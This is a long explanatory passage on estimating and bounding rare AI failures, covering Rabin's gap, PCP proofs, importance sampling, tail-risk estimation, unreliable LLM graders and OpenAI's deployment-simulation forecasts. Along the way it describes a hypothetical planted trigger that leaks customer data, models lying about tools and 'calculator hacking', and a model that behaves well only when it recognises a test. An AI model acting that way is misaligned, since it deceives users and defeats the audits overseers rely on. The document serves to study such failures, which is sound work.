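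### A guaranteed gap

Rabin's theorem guarantees that if *n* is composite, at least 3/4 of the bases are witnesses, meaning that testing any one of them proves *n* is not prime. So a composite number cannot have just one witness among 10<sup>308</sup> bases.

Hamami illustrates this with an urn. We know in advance that either all the balls are white or more than 3/4 are black. We draw a ball at random, put it back, and repeat. One black ball proves that most of the balls are black. If ten draws are all white, either all the balls are white or an event with less than a one-in-a-million chance has occurred.

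Now suppose we know nothing about the mixture. Ten white draws then show only, at the 95% confidence level, that at most about 26% of the balls are black. A thousand white draws lower the limit to 0.3%, the same as in the customer-service audit. More draws keep lowering it, but we can't rule out a single black ball unless we have seen every ball.

The size of the gap determines how many draws we need. The table gives the number that keeps the chance of missing every black ball below one in a million.

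| If there are any black balls, they make up at least | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 3/4 of the urn | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 14 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 14 billion |

Hamami notes in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* that the Miller–Rabin test becomes more reliable as the tester draws more bases, in theory without upper limit. This holds only because each draw has at least a 3/4 chance of exposing a composite. An older test, which checks only whether *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1, has no such guarantee. The number 56,052,361 is 211 × 421 × 631, yet it passes the older test with more than 99% of bases, so ten random bases would all miss it about 92% of the time. Miller–Rabin also checks the earlier numbers in the list, which lets it expose such composites with at least 3/4 of bases.

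Many mathematical claims have no known gap. Easwaran's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had checked millions of cases without finding an exception, but a single exception would make the conjecture false, and nobody knew how likely a random check would be to find one. A long run of successes can also mislead. In 1919 George Pólya proposed that, for any whole number n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257.

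### AI models have no such guarantee

"This model never reveals another customer's data" resembles Goldbach's conjecture more than it resembles "*n* is prime". If the claim were true of some customer-service system, an engineer could add a few lines of code that print another customer's address whenever the prompt is one particular string of ten tokens. The altered system would differ from the original on only one of roughly 10<sup>47</sup> possible strings, so no feasible random sample of these prompts could tell the two apart. Therefore, no theorem can guarantee that every AI system has a gap between never failing and failing often.

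A system can also have a rare fault that nobody planted. The shop agents that Zhao and colleagues tested leaked data in about 92% of conversations where two customers shared a name and zip code, so the chance that three independent conversations of that kind would all miss the fault is only about 0.05%. A random sample of ordinary conversations might contain no such pair of customers. An engineer who already suspects the cause can test conversations of that kind, where the fault appears often, but the auditor who samples the whole month can't rely on a similarly high failure rate.

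Nobody has proved that a failure, if one exists, must affect some minimum share of conversations. Real failures are probably seldom as isolated as the ten-token string, because a model that mishandles one request will often mishandle the same request in other words. This makes the failure easier to find, and testers can use the pattern when they look for failures. But a thousand variants of one unusual request may still make up a tiny share of all conversations.

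If a model fails on one input in a billion, a random sample of a million inputs has a 99.9% chance of containing no failures. For a model that never fails, the chance is 100%, so a sample with no failures barely helps to distinguish between the two models.

### When structure can make up for a missing gap

In some computations, the answers to different inputs are so closely related that random testing can achieve more. Suppose tests have shown that a circuit for multiplying remainders modulo some fixed number is wrong for at most 1% of pairs. Those pairs might include the one we care about, *x* and *y*. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to usually get the right product even then. Their method splits *x* at random into *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and *y* into *y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>, has the circuit multiply each part of *x* by each part of *y*, and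 adds the four products. Each multiplication involves a random pair, so all four are right with probability at least 96%, whatever *x* and *y* are. Repeating this with new splits and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The circuit may still be faulty, but its user can get a reliable answer for every pair without testing them all. The method works because multiplication obeys an exact algebraic rule. Customer service has no known rule of this kind, so an engineer cannot split a customer's request into random requests and add up the replies to get a safe answer to the original.

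### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Computer scientists can also create a gap by rewriting a proof. Suppose a formal proof has 10,000 lines and one of them is wrong. Someone who reads ten random lines will miss the error 99.9% of the time. But anyone with a formal proof can convert it into a longer text that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved this in 1992. The result is called the PCP theorem, after "probabilistically checkable proof".

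If the original proof is correct, the rewritten version always passes the check. If the statement is false, any text offered as its rewritten proof fails each check with probability at least 1/2. After 20 independent checks, the chance of accepting a false statement is less than one in a million. A misprint in the rewritten version of a correct proof might escape notice, but the statement would still be true.

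The rewriting uses polynomials to spread errors. For example, to rewrite the numbers 3 and 5, we list the remainder when 3 + 5*x* is divided by 101, for every whole number *x* from 0 to 100. If someone changes the 5 to a 6, the value stays the same at *x* = 0 and changes at the other 100 places. Any two different formulas of this kind agree in at most one place, so changing one number in the original changes almost every value in the rewritten version.

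Checking a full probabilistically checkable proof takes more than this, because the checker has no correct copy to compare it with. The checker reads a few related entries and tests whether they are consistent with a single polynomial. Further random checks test whether the proof those values encode follows the rules of logic.

No comparable rewriting is available for an arbitrary model's behaviour. In the example with 3 and 5, any two entries determine all the others. Two safe replies from a customer-service model do not determine a third, so one reply can be bad without any of the others changing. An engineer could in principle encode a table of the model's replies so that one bad reply altered most of the entries. In general, though, the engineer would have to run the model on every prompt to build the table, and would then already know whether the model ever failed.

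The PCP theorem also requires a proof to start from. If some prompt makes a model reveal an address, the prompt and the reply are a short proof that the model can do so. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that no prompt will make it do so. Randomised protocols do let one party prove to another that no input fails, but for an arbitrary program, the known protocols require the first party to do about as much work as trying every input.

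The same techniques are more practical for a claim about one finite computation. The record of a model's calculations proves that it produced a particular output, and an engineer can rewrite that record so that others can check it quickly. A company could use such a record to show that a stated model produced the 1,000 replies in an audit, but the replies to all other prompts would remain unchecked.

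## How do auditors estimate failures too rare for an ordinary sample?

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 runs, and an auditor wants to estimate that rate with a standard error of 1 in a million. For a rate *p* estimated from *n* independent runs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so *n* must be about *p* divided by the square of the standard error. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that the auditor would need 10<sup>−5</sup>/(10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, or ten million, runs. Only about 100 of those runs would fail. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the same problem in tests of autonomous vessels, drones and robots, where uneventful runs can use up most of the budget.

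Auditors can manage with far fewer runs if they know something about where the failures are.

### Drawing more cases from where failures are likely

In importance sampling, an auditor over-represents the cases most likely to fail, then corrects the estimate for that over-representation. Suppose 0.1% of a model's inputs are risky and cause a failure 1% of the time, while the rest never do. The overall failure rate is 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000. An ordinary sample of 2,000 inputs would include about two risky ones and have a 98% chance of containing no failures.

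The auditor instead draws 1,000 inputs at random from the risky group and 1,000 from the rest. About ten of the risky inputs cause failures. Risky inputs make up half of this sample but only 0.1% of the population, so they appear 500 times as often as they would in an ordinary sample, and the auditor counts each failure as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 10/500 failures in 2,000 runs, or 1 in 100,000.

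The number of failures typically varies by about three from one sample to another, so the standard error is about 3 in a million. Reducing it to 1 in a million would take about 20,000 runs, which is still only one five-hundredth of ten million. The auditor needs to know how to recognise risky inputs and how common they are, but doesn't need to know in advance that they cause failures 1% of the time.

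Now suppose the auditor is wrong about the ordinary inputs, which also fail once in 100,000 runs. The true rate is then about 2 in 100,000. In 99% of audits, the 1,000 runs on ordinary inputs contain no failures, and the auditor reports about 1 in 100,000, with the same small standard error as before. In the other 1%, an ordinary input fails. Because the auditor has under-represented ordinary inputs by half, that failure counts double and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is 50 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many audits, but almost every audit reports about half the true rate.

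*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) both warn that if the sampling misses an important region of failures, the results look just as they would if that region did not exist. Without the assumption that ordinary inputs never fail, the 1,000 clean runs only put the failure rate of ordinary inputs below 0.3%, by the rule of three, which is 300 times the rate the auditor reported.

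### Learning which inputs are risky

Auditors seldom have a list of risky inputs, so Kim and colleagues used a program to find them. They took nine templates for school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered each problem several times, and a problem counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong. Many of the failures clustered. In a template about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from problems in which 2/7 of the balls were blue.

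The program starts by drawing every name and number equally often. It records which ones occur in problems the model gets wrong, draws those more often, and repeats this for ten rounds. Statisticians call this the cross-entropy method. In the final sample, between 10% and 50% of the draws still come from the original distribution, so every problem has some chance of selection and no single failure can have a very large effect on the estimate.

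The method helped most with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to get an equally narrow interval. On another template, the same model failed on about 2.6% of problems, with no strong pattern, and the method needed almost as many runs as uniform sampling. The reduction in runs tended to be larger when the researchers took a majority vote over more answers, because voting removes one-off slips and leaves the errors that a model makes repeatedly. The method might therefore help less for a company whose model answers each customer only once.

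"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or 1 failure in 100,000. Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues estimated precisely were at least ten times higher. On one template, for example, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. When a model never failed in a million runs, the researchers reported an upper bound on its failure rate of about 5 in a million.

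### Rare responses to a single prompt

A failure can also be rare because a model seldom gives a bad response to a particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely token. With 10,000 random responses drawn for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

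To estimate such rates with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, which made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. They then sampled responses from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original and 1 in 10 under the unsafe version counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The results matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer. For rates near 1 in 10,000, 500 samples could be enough.

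The estimate will usually be too low if the original model sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping the two versions similar, for instance by letting the original model take over after the first few tokens. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

An accurate estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling can easily check the 19% figure, but 10,000 samples could not confirm a rate nearly so low as 1 in a million.

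### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Some methods approach a rare failure through less extreme cases. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. A program takes a story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version at random, with odds that favour harder text. As the program gradually strengthens this preference, it reaches stories that ordinary sampling almost never produces. The researchers know how strong the preference was, so they can correct for it when they estimate how often the model would write such stories without it.

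They compared the stepwise method with 4.2 million ordinary completions of the same prompt, the beginning of a story about a rhinoceros. With a similar number of generated tokens, the stepwise method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower. It also produced examples of the rare texts, some of which repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long answer. The auditor tests some random prompts and notes the length that the longest 10% of answers exceed. A program then makes variants of the prompts behind those answers, keeps only the variants whose answers also exceed that length, and finds a new length that the longest 10% of their answers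 exceed. Repeating this step once gives a third length, which the answer to a random prompt exceeds with a probability of about 10% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000.

This method needs only the model's answers, and the researchers used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts came from an artificial population, made by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. They present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

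Both methods need a score that rises gradually as the system gets closer to the failure, and many failures have no obvious score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes important data. An auditor can tell whether the agent deleted the data, but there may be no natural measure of how close it came to doing so.

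*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks the model's internal calculations for signs of an approaching failure. The program starts many responses at once and pauses them at intervals. It uses the internal calculations to group similar partial responses, then copies some from groups with few responses and drops some from crowded groups. If it makes ten copies of a partial response that counted as 1/1,000 of the sample, each copy counts as 1/10,000. The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, but poor grouping makes it less precise. If the program rarely follows the paths that lead to failure, most estimates will again be too low.

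### Extrapolating from the worst cases so far

An auditor can also use the most dangerous prompts in a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a particular harmful answer, even if the model had never given that answer, and based their forecasts on the ten highest probabilities.

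The forecasts assume that the highest probability, written as 10<sup>−*k*</sup>, grows with the number of prompts so that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies *k* by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the harmful answer once in 10<sup>8</sup> tries, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10<sup>6</sup>. The factor is 6/8, so *k* should fall to 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and to about 3.4 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the harmful answer about once in 2,400 tries.

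Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used to estimate the size of very rare floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. They give a prompt with probability *p* the score −ln(−ln *p*). Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score decreases linearly as the score rises, among the highest scores. They fit this line to their ten points and extend it.

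In the main tests, the researchers asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a dangerous answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Across all experiments, the researchers forecast for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling, although a model could give the same dangerous information in other words.

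A line through the ten worst prompts can't reveal a failure with a separate cause. The shop agents' lookup fault, for example, had no effect unless two customers shared a name and zip code, so the ten worst conversations would not reveal it if none involved such a pair. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

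### Searching for failures

In red teaming, testers try to make a model fail, and often use each result to decide what to try next. This can find failures much faster than random sampling, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how often those failures occur. Red teaming also undermines ordinary statistical tests, because a tester who can stop at any time may continue until chance makes the model look bad.

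*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves the stopping problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a model should be at least 83% accurate on every group of cases that makes up at least 5% of the population. The auditor starts with $1 and bets it on a case from a group that looks weak. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by about 2.18, and each right answer multiplies it by about 0.76. At exactly 83% accuracy this is a fair bet, since 0.17 × 2.18 + 0.83 × 0.76 is about 1. If the model meets the standard in every group, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, whichever groups they choose and whenever they stop. Reaching $20 is therefore strong evidence that at least one group falls below the standard, and four wrong answers in a row at the start would be enough to get there.

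The researchers tested this on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor had no information about the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In some experiments, 20 cases were enough to reach a conclusion.

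If the search finds nothing, the auditor can test a second claim, that this search would find a failing group within a set budget of cases. Once the budget runs out, the auditor can start betting against that claim, and the model passes the audit if the bets succeed. The researchers prove that passing rules out a failing group only in the limit as the budget grows, and only if the auditor would eventually settle on a failing group whenever one exists. In their simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a built-in weakness.

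Suppose an auditor initially gives even odds that a model has a serious failure. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9% if the search would find such a failure 90% of the time, but only to about 47% if it would find one 10% of the time. Because of the 5% minimum group size, a model could also pass even if it always failed on one conversation in a million.

### How to test the assumptions

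Each of these methods replaces samples with an assumption. Importance sampling assumes that the auditor has not neglected any important group of failures. Auditors can test this by running the method on failures common enough to measure directly. Kim and colleagues drew 100 separate samples for each setting and counted how many of the resulting 99% intervals contained the directly measured rate. But they reported savings only for settings where 98 to 100 of the intervals did. An auditor studying a much rarer failure can't rule out bad settings this way, because there is no directly measured rate to check against.

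Yang and colleagues found a way to check estimates of much rarer events, in this case a model's output containing a particular token. They added up the model's step-by-step probabilities for that token over many runs, which gave an accurate reference value even if the token never appeared. They then adjusted a copy of the model to produce the token more often and corrected for the change. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this method took on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling. In tests on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. In the same kind of test, the method of Dorman and colleagues found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

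A token is much easier to define and search for than a harmful action, so methods that work for tokens may not work for harmful actions. An auditor can also repeat the estimate with a different idea of which cases are risky. If the auditor then finds failures that they first treated as almost impossible, the first estimate was too low. A simple way to test stepwise methods is to run the program for longer. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly their own size, so the researchers trusted those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

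An auditor can test an extrapolation by using 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 100,000 will be, then running all 100,000. This checks the extrapolation only up to 100,000 prompts, so a company that expects a billion would have to keep comparing the forecast with real traffic. Someone else can test the auditor's search method by planting faults in copies of the model and counting how many the auditor finds. If the auditor finds 18 of 20, then finding none in the real model is good evidence against faults of the same kind, but much weaker evidence against faults that nobody thought to plant.

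## Which errors does the stated bound leave out?

The auditor of the customer-service model put the month's failure rate below 0.3%. That bound accounts only for the chance that a random sample missed failures. Relying on it also means assuming that the auditor sampled from the right conversations, that the grader judged them correctly, that the model behaved as it normally does, and that nothing has changed since. A larger sample tightens the bound but doesn't correct errors in these assumptions.

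Election polls show roughly how large such errors can be, because the vote later gives the true result. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) discusses a study of polls from 1998 to 2014, in which Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman found that the typical error was about twice what the reported margins implied. The squares of independent errors add, so the other errors must have been about √(2² − 1²), or 1.7, times as large as the sampling error. The factor of two does not apply to surveys in general. Raphael Nishimura pointed out in a comment that small, carefully designed random samples tend to have less total error than huge non-random samples, even though the huge samples have smaller stated margins.

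### Cases the auditor could not have drawn

Suppose the company's log leaves out conversations in which a customer attached a file, and these make up 10% of the month's conversations. A clean sample from the log bounds the failure rate only for the other 90%. If every conversation with an attachment were a breach, the month's rate could be as high as 0.9 × 0.3% + 10%, or about 10.3%. Nobody would expect a rate that high, but the sample doesn't rule it out. If the auditor obtained the missing conversations and a random sample of 300 was also clean, the bound for the whole month would drop to 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.37%, with somewhat less confidence because either of the two bounds could be wrong.

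An auditor with complete records can also count the wrong thing. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily audit at the image-sharing site Pinterest. They estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy, because one item may get no views and another millions. If 0.1% of items break the policy but attract 2% of views, an audit of items would understate how often users see them. User reports can't replace this audit, because many people never report what they see. Across Pinterest's policies, the measured rate correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

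### A grader that makes mistakes

People can read 1,000 conversations, but larger audits usually use an AI model as the grader. Suppose the customer-service model fails in 0.1% of conversations, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. In 100,000 conversations, the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good conversations. The total is 1,089, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the true failure rate. The 95% interval runs from about 1.0% to 1.2%, and grading a million conversations would narrow it without correcting the grader's errors.

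False flags raise the reported failure rate, and missed failures lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two cancel at only one true failure rate, which is about 9% for this grader. The reported rate is too high if the model fails less often than that, and too low if it fails more often. Deployed models usually fail far less than 9% of the time, so false flags are the main problem.

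If the auditor knows how often the grader errs, they can correct the reported rate. Write *c* for the share of failures that the grader catches, *f* for the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, and *p* for the true failure rate. The reported rate is then *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

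In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is 0.1%, as it should be.

However, the auditor has to estimate *f*. Suppose they know only that it lies between 0.9% and 1.1%. The corrected estimate is 0.21% if *f* is 0.9%, but falls slightly below zero if *f* is 1.1%, in which case the auditor would report zero. An uncertainty of a tenth of a percentage point either way about the grader therefore leaves the auditor unable to tell whether the model fails at all.

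To estimate *f* to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, people would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 38,000 good conversations. If they drew those conversations at random from the month, they would also find about 38 failures. They could then estimate the failure rate directly, with an interval from about 0.07% to 0.14%, which is tighter than the corrected estimate.

Prediction-powered inference is a better way to combine the two sources. It starts from the failure rate that people found and adjusts it according to how the grader's flag rate differs between the conversations people checked and the rest. With this grader, the adjustment would narrow the interval by only about 4%. An AI grader saves much more work when failures are common or when its false-flag rate is well below the failure rate.

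### How little auditors may know about their grader

Checks of graders are often much smaller than 38,000 cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. In a check on 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so its false-flag rate was 3 in 94, or 3.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their results, but they had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs the model classified. A check of this size can be good enough for measuring something common, but it would be useless for measuring a failure rate of 0.1%.

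An auditor who only has to decide whether a model meets a standard faces the same difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the standard into the flag rate expected from a model exactly at the limit. If the limit is 0.5%, our grader would flag 0.9 × 0.5% + 1% × 99.5%, or about 1.45%, of such a model's conversations. The auditor certifies a model only if its flag rate is so far below this that luck is unlikely to explain it.

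With 100,000 graded conversations and exact knowledge of the grader's error rates, the cut-off is a flag rate of about 1.38%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a flag rate of about 1.09% and passes easily. If the auditor has instead estimated the error rates from 1,000 good conversations and 100 failures, the cut-off must also allow for errors in those estimates, and it falls to about 0.93%. Even a perfect model would normally exceed that, because the grader wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap" and found it in all the practical methods they compared.

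*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that recovers some of the loss. It uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the grader's error rates, then searches within those ranges for the failure rate and error rates that best fit all the labels, human and AI. This introduces some bias but makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that treats cases separately according to the grader's confidence. These gains are useful, but too small to make a check of 164 cases as precise as one of 38,000.

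When failures are rare, it takes less work for people to reread everything the grader flags. In the example, they would read 1,089 conversations, discard the 999 false flags and report 90 failures, or 0.09%. They would not find the ten failures that the grader missed. To look for those, they would have to sample the 98,911 unflagged conversations, and a clean sample of 1,000 would still be consistent with about 300 failures among them.

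Failures that the grader misses also weaken the bound from a clean audit. If the grader catches 90% of failures and flags nothing in 1,000 conversations, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.33%. If it catches 50%, the bound rises to 0.6%. If the grader never recognises some kind of failure, a clean result gives no bound for that kind.

### When a grader's error rates change

Auditors who save work by checking a grader once and reusing its error rates for every later model can get badly wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which Mistral Large graded two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The difference *c* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The correction formula divides by *c* − *f*, so when that number is small,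 a small mistake in the error rates causes a large mistake in the result. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the grader's error rates on each model before sharing them across models. This removes part of the saving, because a company that replaces its customer-service model would need people to check at least some of the grader's verdicts on the new one.

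Before a new measurement can start at Pinterest, the grader has to meet a minimum standard on cases labelled by policy experts. People then relabel a random part of the daily sample, and the team periodically tests the grader again on fresh expert labels. Dobi and colleagues give the correction formula but prefer to publish the uncorrected rate and watch the grader's error rates for changes. The uncorrected rate keeps the daily figure simple and works well for spotting trends as long as the grader's errors stay steady, but it is less suitable for estimating the true rate of a rare violation.

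A more capable grader helps. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, compared three OpenAI models as graders and found that GPT-5 detected problems better than o3, and o3 better than o1. But some failures are hard for any grader to detect from the model's reply alone. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data without making clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. The model's code deleted whole rows. A grader that read only as far as this reply might have missed the problem, which came to light when the user complained that all their data had gone.

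### OpenAI's forecasts and what happened next

OpenAI's deployment simulation study is valuable because the researchers forecast failure rates and then measured them in real use, whereas most auditors never learn how far off their estimates were. Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and had AI graders count the failures. The roughly 1.3 million conversations came from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving harmful content or emotional harm and nine involving conduct such as lying about tools.

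The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real failure rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome.

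The table gives five of the 20 results, in cases per 100,000 replies. They include some of the best forecasts and the two worst underestimates.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
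| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts, including the retrospective ones. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Across three releases and nine kinds of harmful content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation also predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in seven. The simulation's one error was predicting that sexual content from GPT-5.2 would become rarer, when it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

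Simply assuming that each failure rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall on GPT-5.4 as the simulation did. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and on only 3 of the other 9. This counts in the simulation's favour, because large changes matter most to a company that is deciding whether to release a model, although nobody knows before release which rates will change.

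Sampling intervals also don't allow for clerical errors, such as a miscopied number, which can affect a result. In the comparison, the team had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was actually 267.7, and they found the mistake after seeing the outcomes. Before the corrections, the simulation had the better average score, though not by a statistically significant margin.

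### The worst miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

A sampling interval around the forecast would have fallen far below the observed rate. The forecast used prompts from GPT-5.2's conversations, of which the paper lists about 200,000. If each produced one simulated reply, the forecast is based on about three cases, since the researchers add half a case to every count. The exact 95% interval for 3 cases in 200,000 runs from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, eight times the upper limit, and at that rate the simulation should have produced about 70 cases.

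Chance error in measuring the real rate can't explain the gap either. The paper lists about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4. At the observed rate, they would contain about 246 cases, which gives an interval for the real rate of about 31 to 40 per 100,000. Most of the study's forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but widening this forecast by a factor of five in each direction would still have put its upper limit at only 8.5 per 100,000.

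To find the cause, the researchers ran another simulation in which GPT-5.4 replied to prompts from its own users. Since these prompts came from the right population, any large difference from the observed rate had to come from the simulated environment. Comparing this simulation with the original forecast isolated the effect of using GPT-5.2's prompts. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

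Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was running the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT users, which they have since fixed. Their diagnosis is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But they learned of the problem only by comparing the forecast with real use, and an auditor without that comparison would have reported 1.7 with a narrow interval.

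This test is a poor check on grader errors, because the forecasts and the real-traffic measurements relied on the same graders. An error that affects both equally would leave the forecast looking accurate. In real use, the graders flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm. Their false-flag rate for self-harm is unlikely to be much higher than that, but a rate that low could still account for every flag.

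The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehaviour outside the list of 20. They found none in GPT-5.4's traffic and concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the automated search notices any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. As evidence, the researchers report that the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they acknowledge that this is a single, fairly common behaviour.

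### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test prompt, an auditor could run a million of them, find no failures and report a bound of 3 in a million. That bound would be correct for test prompts, but the failure rate in ordinary use would be more than 3,000 times higher.

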